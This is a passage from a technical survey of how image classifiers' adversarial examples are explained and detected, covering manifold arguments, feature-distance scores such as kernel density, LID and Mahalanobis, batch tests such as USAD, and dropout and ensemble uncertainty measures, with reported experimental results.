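HMC is too slow for large networks, and faster approximations don't reliably meet the second condition. Gal and Smith found "holes" in the uncertainty of a dropout network trained on MNIST, areas far from the data where its mutual information was close to zero. By searching for these holes, they produced meaningless images that the network classified with more than 90% probability in 76% of attempts, though they made only 15 images. Combining several dropout networks closed some of the holes.

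The first condition is also hard to meet, because nobody can list every change to a photograph that preserves its class and build them all into a network. Gal and Smith take good accuracy on new test images as evidence that networks learn to be invariant to many of these changes. But a network with excellent test accuracy can still misclassify some input close to almost every image.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

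Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using data whose manifold they knew exactly. Their two classes were the surfaces of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million random points, tested it on another 20 million, and found no errors.

They then ran an iterative attack that returned the point to its own sphere after every step, which kept it on the manifold. The attack still found errors, so adversarial examples don't have to be improbable inputs. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error was 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

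High-dimensional geometry explains why a model's errors can be rare yet close to typical inputs. Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a model misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With a 1% error rate in 500 dimensions, this limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. It holds however the errors are arranged, so a different architecture can raise the limit only by reducing the error rate.

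Gal and Smith reply that the network did not meet their first condition. A rotation-invariant model would need only one training point from each sphere to classify the rest correctly, so it would have no adversarial examples on the spheres. This answer works for spheres because the right invariance is obvious. For photographs, there may still be errors that no measure of distance from the manifold could detect.

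Stutz and colleagues looked for such errors in more realistic images. They trained generative models of each class and changed the few numbers that each model decodes into an image, rather than the pixels. The attacks changed an image's content, for instance by removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. They were significantly harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, and some weren't exactly on the manifold because the generative models were approximate.

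More training data made on-manifold attacks less successful as it reduced the test error, but it hardly affected ordinary attacks on normally trained networks. Stutz and colleagues concluded that errors on the manifold are failures to generalise, while ordinary adversarial examples are a separate problem. On-manifold examples show that an off-manifold detector can't catch every possible attack. But finding them took a method designed to stay on the manifold, and FGSM has no such constraint, which is fairly good news for detecting it.

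### Perturbations that predict the class

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a perturbation often contains real evidence for the wrong class, whereas the manifold argument can make it seem like meaningless noise that exploits a gap in training. Images have patterns that predict their class on ordinary data but that a small change can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label.

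"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) describes a test of whether adversarial perturbations contain information useful for classification. The researchers changed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a target class, then relabelled it as that class. The resulting training set looks mislabelled to a person, because a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on clean, correctly labelled ones. If the perturbations were meaningless, the new network should have done no better than the 10% accuracy expected from guessing, but it reached 63.3% when the target classes were random.

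In a harder version, every image of one class received the same wrong target, so relying on the visible shapes would consistently give the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help identify the target class in unaltered images.

This doesn't establish that all adversarial examples work this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a network can't learn to classify clean images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes Ilyas and colleagues' interpretation by comparing such features in supervised and self-supervised learning, which trains without class labels. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues also used targeted attacks, whereas standard FGSM only moves an input away from the correct class.

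Both views can be right. An attacked image of a dog may have the shape of a dog and fine patterns typical of cats, a combination that may be very rare even if each part is natural. But the image may be hard to detect, because a network that relies heavily on the fine patterns may represent it much like an ordinary cat. This would be Feinman and colleagues' difficult second case, in which the input is close to the wrong class and far from the boundary.

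### Unlikely, unusual or uncertain

Calling an attacked image "out of distribution" can mean that its pixels are improbable, that its features in the network's hidden layers are unusual, or that the network's output is uncertain. Any of these can be true without the others, and the manifold argument directly supports only the claim about pixels. Detectors mostly measure features or outputs, partly because the probability of an image is hard to estimate.

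The noisy images in Gal and Smith's experiment are improbable inputs that lie off the data manifold, but the ordinary network's predictions for them showed little uncertainty. It changed its label on only 3% of them, and its entropy stayed below 0.1. Salvatore and colleagues' altered noise images are a more extreme case, since they look like no natural photograph and the network classifies them with more than 90% confidence.

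An image can also have unusual features and still be classified confidently. Feinman and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 images before and after the BIM-b attack. Density in the last hidden layer fell for 98.8% of the images, but dropout uncertainty rose for only 4.0%. The attack had probably moved most of them so far past the decision boundary that switching off units no longer affected the prediction.

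*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides recent evidence that attacked images have unusual features. It studies models that represent images and text in a shared space, where the representations vary strongly in a few directions and little in the rest. It shows mathematically that, if representations have this structure, an attacked image should on average be farther from a random clean image than its original is. These distances are between representations, not pixels. The uneven structure was weaker in a ResNet-50 trained on labelled photographs, so the result is less certain to carry over to ordinary classifiers.

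Altered pixels can also produce ordinary features. In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues adjusted the pixels of one image until its features in the last hidden layer nearly matched those of a second, unrelated image. With a standard network, the result still looked more like the first image. A density score computed from that layer would be unlikely to flag the result, because its features are very close to those of a normal training example.

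Finally, a network can be uncertain about a natural image. Gal and Smith give the example of a handwritten digit that could be either a 1 or a 7. Such digits occur in the data, and more training wouldn't settle which label is right. Predictive entropy should be high for this digit even though nobody has attacked it. Mutual information should be low, because different settings of the weights all split the probability between 1 and 7 in a similar way.

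## Measuring an input's distance from the training data inside the network

Distance-based detectors compare a network's activations for an input with its activations for clean images. Three scores for this comparison recur in the research: kernel density, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) and the Mahalanobis score.

### Why not measure distance in pixels?

FGSM barely changes how far an image is from the training data in pixel space. With ε = 8/255, it moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of at most 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.7, so the image's distance from any training image changes by at most 1.7. By comparison, two images whose values all differ by 0.25 are 13.9 apart. An attacked image will therefore usually have nearly the same neighbours as the original.

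However, a successful attack must change the features in the last hidden layer enough to alter the label. Feinman and colleagues add that deeper layers tend to straighten the curved surfaces on which the images of each class lie. Straight-line distance is more meaningful in those layers than in pixel space, where two images can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface.

The detector needs access to the network's activations, so someone who sees only the labels returned by a remote service can't compute any of these scores.

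### Kernel density

Feinman and colleagues compute kernel density from an input's features in the last hidden layer:

K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

Here φ(x) is the list of features for input x, the xᵢ are the training images of the class the network predicts for x, and σ is the bandwidth. A training image contributes 1 if its features match the input's exactly, 0.37 if they are one bandwidth away, and 0.02 if they are two bandwidths away. If an attack makes the network label a dog "cat", the sum runs over the training images of cats, and a low total means few of them have features similar to the dog's.

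The bandwidth determines how much distant training images count. Suppose input A has two training images at distances of 0.5 and 3, while input B has two at a distance of 1.

| Bandwidth | Density of A | Density of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.0000002 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 1.88 |

With the smallest bandwidth, only A's nearest training image matters, and A looks far more typical than B. The density is then high right next to the training images and low between them, so a clean test image that falls in a gap looks suspicious. With the largest bandwidth, distant images count almost as much as near ones, and B has the higher density. This blurs the edges of the class's region, so an input well outside it can still get a high density. More training images fill the gaps, which makes a smaller bandwidth usable.

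Feinman and colleagues describe choosing the bandwidth that makes the training data most probable. Ma and colleagues instead chose the bandwidth with the best detection AUROC, averaged over five attacks, which was 3.79 for MNIST, 0.26 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for SVHN. The MNIST value is more than 14 times the CIFAR-10 value, so a setting that works for one network and dataset may be useless for another. The method Ma and colleagues used also requires examples of the attacks, which a user may not have.

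To score an input, the detector runs it through the network once and then computes its distance from every training image of the predicted class. For CIFAR-10, the detector must store the features of all 50,000 training images and compare each input with 5,000 of them.

Kernel density misses attacked images that land near the wrong class's region, and it also doesn't measure how a point's neighbours are arranged. Ma and colleagues compare a normal point and an adversarial point that each have 50 neighbours, the same average distance to them (0.19) and the same kernel density (0.92). No density threshold can separate the two points, but their local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates differ, at 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

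### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimates how many dimensions the data spread in around an input, based on how volume grows with distance. Doubling the radius multiplies a disc's area by 2² and a ball's volume by 2³, and in each case the exponent is the dimension. LID replaces volume with F(r), the probability that a data point lies within distance r of the input. It is defined as the limit of r F′(r)/F(r) as r shrinks to zero. If F(r) is proportional to rᵐ, this ratio equals m.

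A finite dataset doesn't allow anyone to take that limit, so Ma and colleagues estimate LID from the distances r₁, …, rₖ to the k nearest neighbours, where rₖ is the largest:

LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ/rₖ)]⁻¹

With four neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms are −1.39, −0.69, −0.29 and 0. Their average is −0.59, so the estimate is about 1.7. With distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the average is −0.08 and the estimate is about 12.5. In the second case, a sphere growing around the input contains no neighbours until its radius reaches 3.4 but contains all four by a radius of 4, a sudden increase typical of high-dimensional spaces.

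Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is high when an input's nearest neighbours are all about equally far away. Doubling every distance leaves the estimate unchanged, so LID isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

#### Why an attacked input should score high

Ma and colleagues offer an intuitive argument, not a proof, that when an attack pushes an image off the data manifold, its neighbours are likely to come from several manifolds, which together span many more dimensions than any one of them.

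Even when there is only one manifold, an input's estimated LID can rise when it moves off that manifold. Suppose an input and four training points lie on a straight line, with the points at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 from the input. The input's estimated LID is 1.7. If the input moves 3 units at right angles to the line, the distances become 3.2, 3.6, 4.2 and 5, and the estimate rises to 4.2. It rises because every neighbour is now at least 3 units away, which makes the distances more alike.

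#### Building the detector

Ma and colleagues divided clean images into minibatches of 100, made an attacked and a noisy copy of each image, and ran all of them through the network. At each layer, they found an image's k nearest neighbours among the clean minibatch's activations and used them to estimate its local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). They counted pooling, dropout and similar operations as layers, so each CIFAR-10 image had 26 LID values. They then trained a logistic regression on these values to separate attacked images from clean and noisy ones. To score a new image, the detector compares it with a minibatch of clean training images.

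They tuned k by detection AUROC, choosing 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 30 for SVHN. Performance was less sensitive to k than the performance of kernel density was to its bandwidth.

On CIFAR-10, LID began to distinguish images attacked with C&W only at the fully connected layers near the end of the network, and did so most clearly in the softmax output. Clean and noisy images had almost the same scores there, which suggests that the network largely filters out random noise but not the attack.

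Searching for neighbours within a minibatch avoids searching the full dataset, which can take too much computation to be practical. But the estimates are unstable with so few images. Detection improved when Ma and colleagues increased the minibatch size to 1,000.

Small minibatches also make the score less local than its name implies. A random minibatch of 100 images from ten equally common classes contains about ten images of each class, so the 20 nearest neighbours of any image, clean or attacked, must include some from other classes. LID therefore partly measures how much closer an image is to one class than to the rest. For example, a clean image with ten neighbours at a distance of 1 and ten at a distance of 5 has an LID of 1.2. An attacked image with ten at 3 and ten at 5 is less firmly inside one class, so its LID is higher, at 3.9.

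LID can't detect an attack that reproduces the features of a real image of the wrong class in every layer. Ma and colleagues tested a weaker form of evasion by making the C&W attack also minimise LID at the layer just before softmax. When the detector used only that layer, the attack failed on 100% of MNIST images, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images. When the detector used every layer, the attack always failed. This is limited evidence that LID can withstand a determined attacker, because they tested only one attack, aimed at one layer, and left attacks with different confidence settings for future work.

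### The Mahalanobis score

Both detectors above use Euclidean distance, which treats every direction the same way. Features usually vary more in some directions than in others, and the Mahalanobis distance adjusts for this. Suppose a class has its mean at (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, while the second is four away and would be very unusual for that class.

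Lee and colleagues compute the mean feature vector μ of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary around their class means. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest mean:

M(x) = max over classes c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The two points therefore score −1 and −16. Lee and colleagues call this a confidence score because inputs with higher values look more typical. If the features of each class follow a normal distribution, the log of the probability density around the nearest mean is half the score plus a constant. A detector reverses the sign to turn the score into a suspicion score.

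#### The link to softmax

There is a reason to assume normal distributions with a shared covariance matrix. Under that assumption, Bayes' rule gives the log probability of class c for features f, leaving out terms that are the same for every class:

μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ f − ½ μ_cᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_c + ln P(c)

This is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, like a logit in the network's last layer. A softmax classifier therefore has exactly the right form for features with these distributions.

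The reverse doesn't follow, because a softmax classifier can also work well on features with other distributions. Lee and colleagues claim only that the features "might" be normal. As evidence, they report that picking the class with the nearest mean, by Mahalanobis distance, was about as accurate as softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This shows that the class means separate the classes well, but features with many other distributions would give the same result.

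One of the omitted terms is −½ fᵀ Σ⁻¹ f, which becomes very negative when features are far from all the classes. It is the same for every class, so it has no effect on the softmax probabilities, but the Mahalanobis score includes it. Suppose there is one feature with a variance of 1, and two equally common classes have means of −1 and 1. At f = 1, softmax gives the second class a probability of 88%, and the squared distance to its mean is 0. At f = 10, the probability rises above 99.99999%, even though the input is now far from the training data for both classes and the squared distance is 81.

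#### Layers and input pre-processing

Lee and colleagues calculate a score at the end of each block of layers. They first average each channel of a convolutional layer over all positions in the image, which leaves one number per channel and reduces the computation. They then use logistic regression to learn a weight for each layer's score, and the detector adds up the weighted scores. The weights are close to zero for layers that don't help with detection.

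In a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, features from earlier layers were often better for detecting DeepFool images than the final features. Ma and colleagues found the opposite when they used LID scores to detect C&W images. The networks, attacks and scores all differed, so choosing a single layer in advance would be risky.

Before computing each score, the detector also changes the input slightly:

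x̂ = x + ε sign(∇x M(x))

This is the FGSM formula with the loss replaced by the confidence score, so the step makes the input look more normal. The step helps if it raises the scores of clean inputs more than those of abnormal ones, because that widens the gap between them. The ε here is a detector setting, unrelated to the size of the attack.

With a network trained on CIFAR-10, the basic score from the last layer detected 54.51% of SVHN images at a 5% false alarm rate. Adding pre-processing alone raised this to 92.26%, combining layers alone raised it to 91.45%, and doing both raised it to 96.42%. However, Lee and colleagues tuned these detectors using SVHN images, the same kind of images the detectors were tested on.

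The score needs much less storage than kernel density. With 512 features and ten classes, the means and covariance matrix contain about 267,000 numbers, compared with 25.6 million for the features of 50,000 training images. Pre-processing makes each input slower to score, because it requires a gradient for every layer used.

Sharing one covariance matrix can cause errors when some classes vary more than others. If cat pictures vary a lot and truck pictures very little, the score may flag a genuine but unusual cat while accepting features that no real truck has. The means and covariance depend on the quality of the training data, although Lee and colleagues found detection remained good with fewer CIFAR-10 training images or some random labels. As with kernel density, an attacked image whose features land close to the wrong class's mean will look normal.

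### Testing a whole batch

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (June 2026) proposed Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection (*USAD*), which tests whether a batch of incoming images comes from the same distribution as a set of clean reference images.

Earlier batch tests mostly used maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of two sets of features after a kernel transformation. Zhou and colleagues found that such a test flagged 91.43% of attacked batches of 100 images but only 59.30% of attacked batches of 20. An attack can change how spread out the features are without moving their average much, so USAD uses two statistics that detect other changes.

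Variance discrepancy (VD) compares the spread of last-hidden-layer features in the reference images with their spread in the incoming images. A Gaussian kernel gives each pair of images a similarity between 0 and 1, and the spread of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between different images in it. VD is the squared difference between the two spreads. If the average similarity is 0.7 among the reference images and 0.5 among the incoming ones, the spreads are 0.3 and 0.5 and VD is 0.04. Because the difference is squared, VD also increases when attacked images are unusually similar to each other.

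Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) compares how much the features change when an image changes slightly. USAD adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1/255 to each image 200 times and computes the covariance matrix of the resulting features. PCD measures how much these matrices differ between the two sets. Zhou and colleagues expect attacked images to have less stable features because these images tend to lie near decision boundaries.

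USAD combines VD and PCD using the inverse of their covariance matrix, as in the Mahalanobis distance. This reduces the weight of any evidence they share.

#### The false-alarm guarantee

To set the threshold, USAD pools the reference and incoming images, randomly splits the pool into two new sets 100 times, and recomputes the combined statistic for each split. It flags the batch only if the original statistic ranks among the top 5 of all 101 values. If the incoming images come from the same distribution as the reference images, the original split behaves like another random split, so its chance of ranking in the top 5 is at most 5/101, just under 5%. This bound holds for any batch size, and setting the threshold requires no examples of attacks.

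The guarantee applies to the batch as a whole, and only if the reference images are representative. Zhou and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10.1, a set of clean images that differs slightly from CIFAR-10. PCD flagged 7.77% of these batches and VD flagged 9.75%, both above 5%. After the thresholds were raised so that each method flagged only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches, both still detected more than 99% of batches attacked with PGD at ε = 4/255.

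#### Results on FGSM

Zhou and colleagues tested batches of 50 FGSM images, all of which had fooled the classifier. They used an 18-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. The table shows the share of batches flagged at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| ε | CIFAR-10: VD | CIFAR-10: PCD | CIFAR-10: USAD | ImageNet: VD | ImageNet: PCD | ImageNet: USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 79.4% | 31.1% | 81.0% | 4.3% | 9.2% | 13.5% |
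| 2/255 | 83.5% | 30.3% | 84.2% | 12.7% | 21.0% | 31.2% |
| 4/255 | 94.5% | 95.0% | 98.7% | 51.6% | 93.1% | 96.6% |
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |

At the usual ε of 8/255, USAD and an earlier test based on maximum mean discrepancy both flagged every attacked batch. USAD outperformed the earlier test at smaller ε. At 4/255, the earlier test flagged 68.2% of CIFAR-10 batches and 40.2% of ImageNet batches. But on ImageNet at 1/255, USAD missed most attacked batches, and VD flagged them no more often than its false-alarm rate.

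FGSM wasn't consistently easier to detect than stronger attacks. Of the five attacks tested on CIFAR-10, it was the easiest to detect at a perturbation size of 1/255 but the hardest at 3/255, where USAD flagged 85.8% of FGSM batches and all batches from the other attacks.

USAD was also harder to evade than VD alone. When Zhou and colleagues designed PGD attacks to keep the relevant statistic low, VD flagged 18.6% of batches of ten images, while USAD flagged 81.8%. But against a C&W attack designed to evade it, USAD flagged only 44.8% of batches, even with 50 images in each. USAD took 0.132 seconds to test a batch of 50 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.016 seconds for VD.

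#### Single attacked images

USAD can't determine whether a particular image is adversarial. VD isn't defined for a batch of one because it depends on similarities between pairs of images. Zhou and colleagues show how to calculate each image's contribution to the statistics, which could help decide which images in a flagged batch to inspect first. However, the false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover these contributions.

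Detection also becomes much harder when most of the batch is clean. Zhou and colleagues mixed clean images with PGD images at ε = 8/255, using 100 reference images. When 10% of the batch was attacked, USAD flagged 65.0% of 50-image batches and 96.1% of 1,000-image batches. When 5% was attacked, it flagged 15.0% and 39.6%, respectively.

If the share of adversarial images in a batch halves, detecting them takes roughly four times the effective sample size, which is nm/(n + m) for n reference images and m incoming images. With 100 reference images, the effective sample size stays below 100 however many images come in, so waiting for a larger batch helps less and less unless the reference set grows too.

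USAD flagged 5.0% of batches in which one of the 50 images was attacked, no more than the false-alarm rate it allows for clean batches. This case is close to what a per-image detector has to handle. Zhou and colleagues suggest running a per-image detector on batches that USAD flags, but an attacker who sends a single image among ordinary traffic would rarely trigger that second check.

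## Measuring the classifier's uncertainty about an input

Kernel density, LID and the Mahalanobis score compare an input's features with those of clean images. Uncertainty scores use only the predicted class probabilities for the input, sometimes from several runs or several networks. Researchers use these scores in the hope that a network's predictions will be less certain when an attack has moved an image away from the training data.

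### Scores from one set of probabilities

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the winning class. A detector subtracts it from 1, so that higher values are more suspicious. Predictive entropy uses all the probabilities:

H(p) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₘ ln pₘ)

Entropy is 0 when one class has a probability of 1. It is highest when all m classes are equally likely, where it equals ln m (0.693 for two classes and 2.303 for ten).

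The highest class probability and the entropy always rank images by uncertainty in the same order when there are two classes, but they can rank them differently when there are ten. Suppose a ten-class network gives "cat" a probability of 50% for each of two images. The entropy is 0.693 for the first image if "dog" gets the other 50%, and 1.79 for the second if the nine other classes share it equally.

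Neither score shows why the network is uncertain. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) distinguishes two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data. For example, a model that predicts fair coin flips should give heads a probability of 50% however many flips it was trained on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. If the training data contain too little information about an input, different settings of the weights may fit the data well but give different predictions for that input. More training data of the right kind would reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty.

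If attacked images lie away from the training data, a detector should measure epistemic uncertainty. Predictive entropy combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so a natural but ambiguous digit can cause a false alarm.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Measuring epistemic uncertainty takes several plausible settings of the weights, and dropout is a cheap way to get them. During training, dropout switches off random units so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn dropout off when training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on:

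1. Run the same image through the network T times, switching off a new random set of units each time. Run t gives the probabilities pₜ.
2. Average the T sets of probabilities to get p̄.
3. Compare the individual runs with the average.

The comparison can use either of two scores:

- Mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ)
- Dropout variance = (1/T) Σₜ (pₜₖ − p̄ₖ)², averaged over the classes k

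In Bayesian terms, each run uses weights sampled from an approximate distribution. Mutual information is how much one would expect to learn about the weights from the image's true label.

Feinman and colleagues used 50 runs and a dropout rate of 50%, applied only in the last few layers. Because the earlier layers have no dropout, they produce the same features in every run, so the detector can compute those features once and repeat only the last few layers.

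Three small examples with two classes and two runs show what each score measures. The variance here is the sum over both classes.

| Example | Run 1 | Run 2 | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Summed variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both runs undecided | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs disagree | (0.95, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.95) | 0.693 | 0.495 | 0.405 |
| Both runs confident | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |

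The undecided runs and the disagreeing runs both average to (0.5, 0.5), so both sets have a predictive entropy of 0.6931. But each disagreeing run is confident, with an entropy of only 0.1985. Subtracting this from the predictive entropy gives a mutual information of 0.4946. The mutual information of the undecided runs is 0 because each run already has an entropy of 0.6931.

### Why variance behaves like mutual information

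Feinman and colleagues used dropout variance, which has no obvious connection to information theory. Smith and Gal explain its success by showing that it approximates mutual information, which they write as

Σₖ [(1/T) Σₜ pₜₖ ln pₜₖ − p̄ₖ ln p̄ₖ]

When p is close to 1, ln p is approximately p − 1. Replacing both logarithms gives

Σₖ [(1/T) Σₜ pₜₖ(pₜₖ − 1) − p̄ₖ(p̄ₖ − 1)]

The average of pₜₖ over the runs is p̄ₖ, so the terms without squares cancel. This leaves, for each class, the average of the squares minus the square of the average, which is the variance. In the example where the runs disagree, each class has probabilities 0.45 above and below the mean of 0.5, so its variance is 0.45² = 0.2025. The variances of the two classes add up to 0.405.

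The approximation is poor for small probabilities. At p = 0.05, ln p is −3.0 but p − 1 is only −0.95. Two images can therefore have the same variance and very different mutual information. If two runs on one image give class probabilities of (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), the summed variance and the mutual information are both 0.005. If two runs on another image give (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), the summed variance is still 0.005, but the mutual information is 0.036, about seven times as high.

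### Ensembles and evidential networks

An ensemble replaces the dropout runs with separate networks trained from different random starting weights. Each network counts as one run, and the formulas stay the same. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) used ensembles of ten networks, which they call the de facto gold standard. They describe dropout as a local method because its runs are all variations on one trained network, whereas separately trained networks can reach quite different solutions. Ten networks take ten times as much training as one.

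An evidential network needs only one run to measure uncertainty. It outputs a non-negative amount of evidence eₖ for each class k instead of a probability. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters αₖ of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. If S is the sum of the parameters, the predicted probability of class k is αₖ/S, and a common uncertainty score is m/S for m classes.

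With two classes and no evidence, the parameters are (1, 1), the prediction is 50–50 and the uncertainty score is 1. With 99 units of evidence for each class, the prediction is still 50–50, but the score falls to 2/200, or 0.01. An even prediction with a low score is meant to indicate that the input is ambiguous but of a familiar kind. However, the evidence is itself an output of the network. Training constrains it only on inputs like the training data, and an attacker who can compute gradients can try to raise it.

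In all these methods, the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model as well as the image. Schweighofer and colleagues stress that the average entropy of the runs is a property of the networks making the prediction. It can be higher or lower than the image's true ambiguity. An attack could make every run give two classes a probability of 50% each for a clear photograph of a dog, and the formulas would attribute all the uncertainty to ambiguous data.

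### Testing the scores on blended digits

Smith and Gal tested whether mutual information can distinguish ambiguous but natural images from unnatural ones. They blended pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. The first was to average the pixels, which produces two faint overlapping digits, unlike anything in the training set. The second was to compress both digits into a few numbers with an autoencoder, blend those numbers and decode the result, which produces an image closer to a real digit of uncertain class.

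Predictive entropy was high for both autoencoder and pixel blends wherever the class was ambiguous. Mutual information stayed roughly constant along the autoencoder blends but peaked clearly along the pixel blends. The same difference appeared at the midpoints between 3,000 random pairs of test digits from different classes. A score for off-manifold images should behave this way if the autoencoder captures the manifold reasonably well. However, unlike adversarial examples, the pixel blends were not optimised to fool the network.

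Smith and Gal used a dropout network to map entropy and mutual information over the two-dimensional latent space of an MNIST autoencoder. Between neighbouring clusters of digits, entropy was high and mutual information low, as expected from the blending test. Far from all the digits, the map had the "holes" of false confidence described in their theoretical paper. In other distant regions, entropy was high but mutual information was low, so the latter, supposedly the better score, would have missed images that entropy flagged.

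Smith and Gal attribute the holes to the way dropout approximates the distribution over weights. The approximation tends to cover one group of good weight settings and miss others that would give different answers far from the data. Pooling several separately trained dropout networks closes some of the holes, but Smith and Gal warn that this may not recover the full distribution, because training would have to reach every group of good settings about equally often.

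### Confident errors

None of these scores can detect a wrong answer if every run assigns it a high probability. In the example with two runs of (0.99, 0.01), the scores are the same whether the class with probability 0.99 is right or wrong.

Mutual information is also low whenever predictive entropy is low, because it equals predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual runs, which is never negative. With two classes and an averaged probability of 99% for the winning class, predictive entropy is 0.056 nats, so mutual information can't be higher than that. Dropout variance must be small too, because a confident average limits how much the individual runs can vary.

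Smith and Gal note that attacks tend to lower entropy as a side effect, because they are designed to reduce the correct class's probability or concentrate probability on a target class. With two classes, any probability the correct class loses goes to the wrong one, so once the label has flipped, shifting more probability makes the network more confident. With ten classes, standard FGSM is designed only to reduce the correct class's probability, and the remaining probability may be spread over several other classes.

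Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked a single image with BIM at increasing values of ε. Epistemic uncertainty, aleatoric uncertainty and entropy all peaked at about the point where the label changed, then fell as the network became confident in the wrong class. A detector based on high uncertainty therefore works best against attacks that only just succeed.

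### How often FGSM raises dropout variance

Feinman and colleagues measured whether an attack made the network more uncertain about an image. They also compared each attacked image with a copy of the original that had noise added to it, equal in size to the attack's perturbation. The table shows the share of images whose dropout variance was higher after the attack.

| Attack | MNIST: higher than clean | MNIST: higher than noisy | CIFAR-10: higher than clean | CIFAR-10: higher than noisy |
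|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 79.5% | 74.7% | 68.2% |
| BIM-a | 99.2% | 99.5% | 83.4% | 83.3% |
| BIM-b | 60.7% | 35.6% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 97.5% | 93.5% | 87.4% |
| C&W | 98.5% | 96.6% | 92.9% | 88.2% |

On both datasets, FGSM left the network more uncertain than random noise did in more than half of the comparisons. The figure would be near 50% if attacks and noise had the same effect, so the uncertainty isn't only a response to the size of the change. But for almost a third of the CIFAR-10 images, random noise left the network at least as uncertain as FGSM did.

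The two BIM rows fit the pattern Tuna and colleagues saw. BIM-a stops just after the label changes, where uncertainty should be near its peak, while BIM-b continues into the region where the classifier is confident. FGSM falls between the two, probably because its fixed step overshoots by different amounts on different images.

FGSM also lowered kernel density for 95.6% of MNIST images and 70.1% of CIFAR-10 images. Density was lower than for the noisy copies in 90.0% of cases on MNIST and 69.6% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, density was no more reliable than uncertainty against FGSM, although it was far more reliable against BIM-b.

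These percentages overstate how well a detector would do. They come from comparing each attacked image with a clean or noisy version of the same image, which a real detector wouldn't have. Suppose an attack raises one image's variance from 0.01 to 0.02, while a different clean image has a variance of 0.05. The attacked image counts as a success in the table, but any threshold that flags it also flags the clean one. The network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was only 82.6%, so it was probably uncertain about many of them.

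### Photographs of cats and dogs

Smith and Gal tested detection more directly, using photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with dropout and a new output layer, and ran it 20 times on each image. They attacked the images with FGSM, BIM and the momentum iterative method (MIM), which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. The detector had to separate the attacked images from a mixture of clean and noisy ones.

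The table shows AUROC for the dropout network. The last column leaves out attacked images whose label didn't change.

| Attack | ε | Labels changed | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Mutual information, successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5 | 56.3% | 42.6% | 55.7% | 49.7% |
| FGSM | 10 | 54.7% | 48.0% | 52.9% | 49.1% |
| BIM | 5 | 90.0% | 7.1% | 72.8% | 73.3% |
| BIM | 10 | 91.7% | 6.9% | 70.8% | 72.3% |
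| MIM | 5 | 91.7% | 4.8% | 65.7% | 66.9% |
| MIM | 10 | 90.7% | 5.3% | 66.1% | 66.5% |

Mutual information helped somewhat in detecting the iterative attacks but hardly at all in detecting FGSM. Smith and Gal suspect this is related to FGSM's low success rate, since it changed only about half the labels, and they say the question needs more work. Failed attacks alone can't explain the result, because removing them reduced the AUROC on FGSM to 49.7% and 49.1%, no better than guessing.

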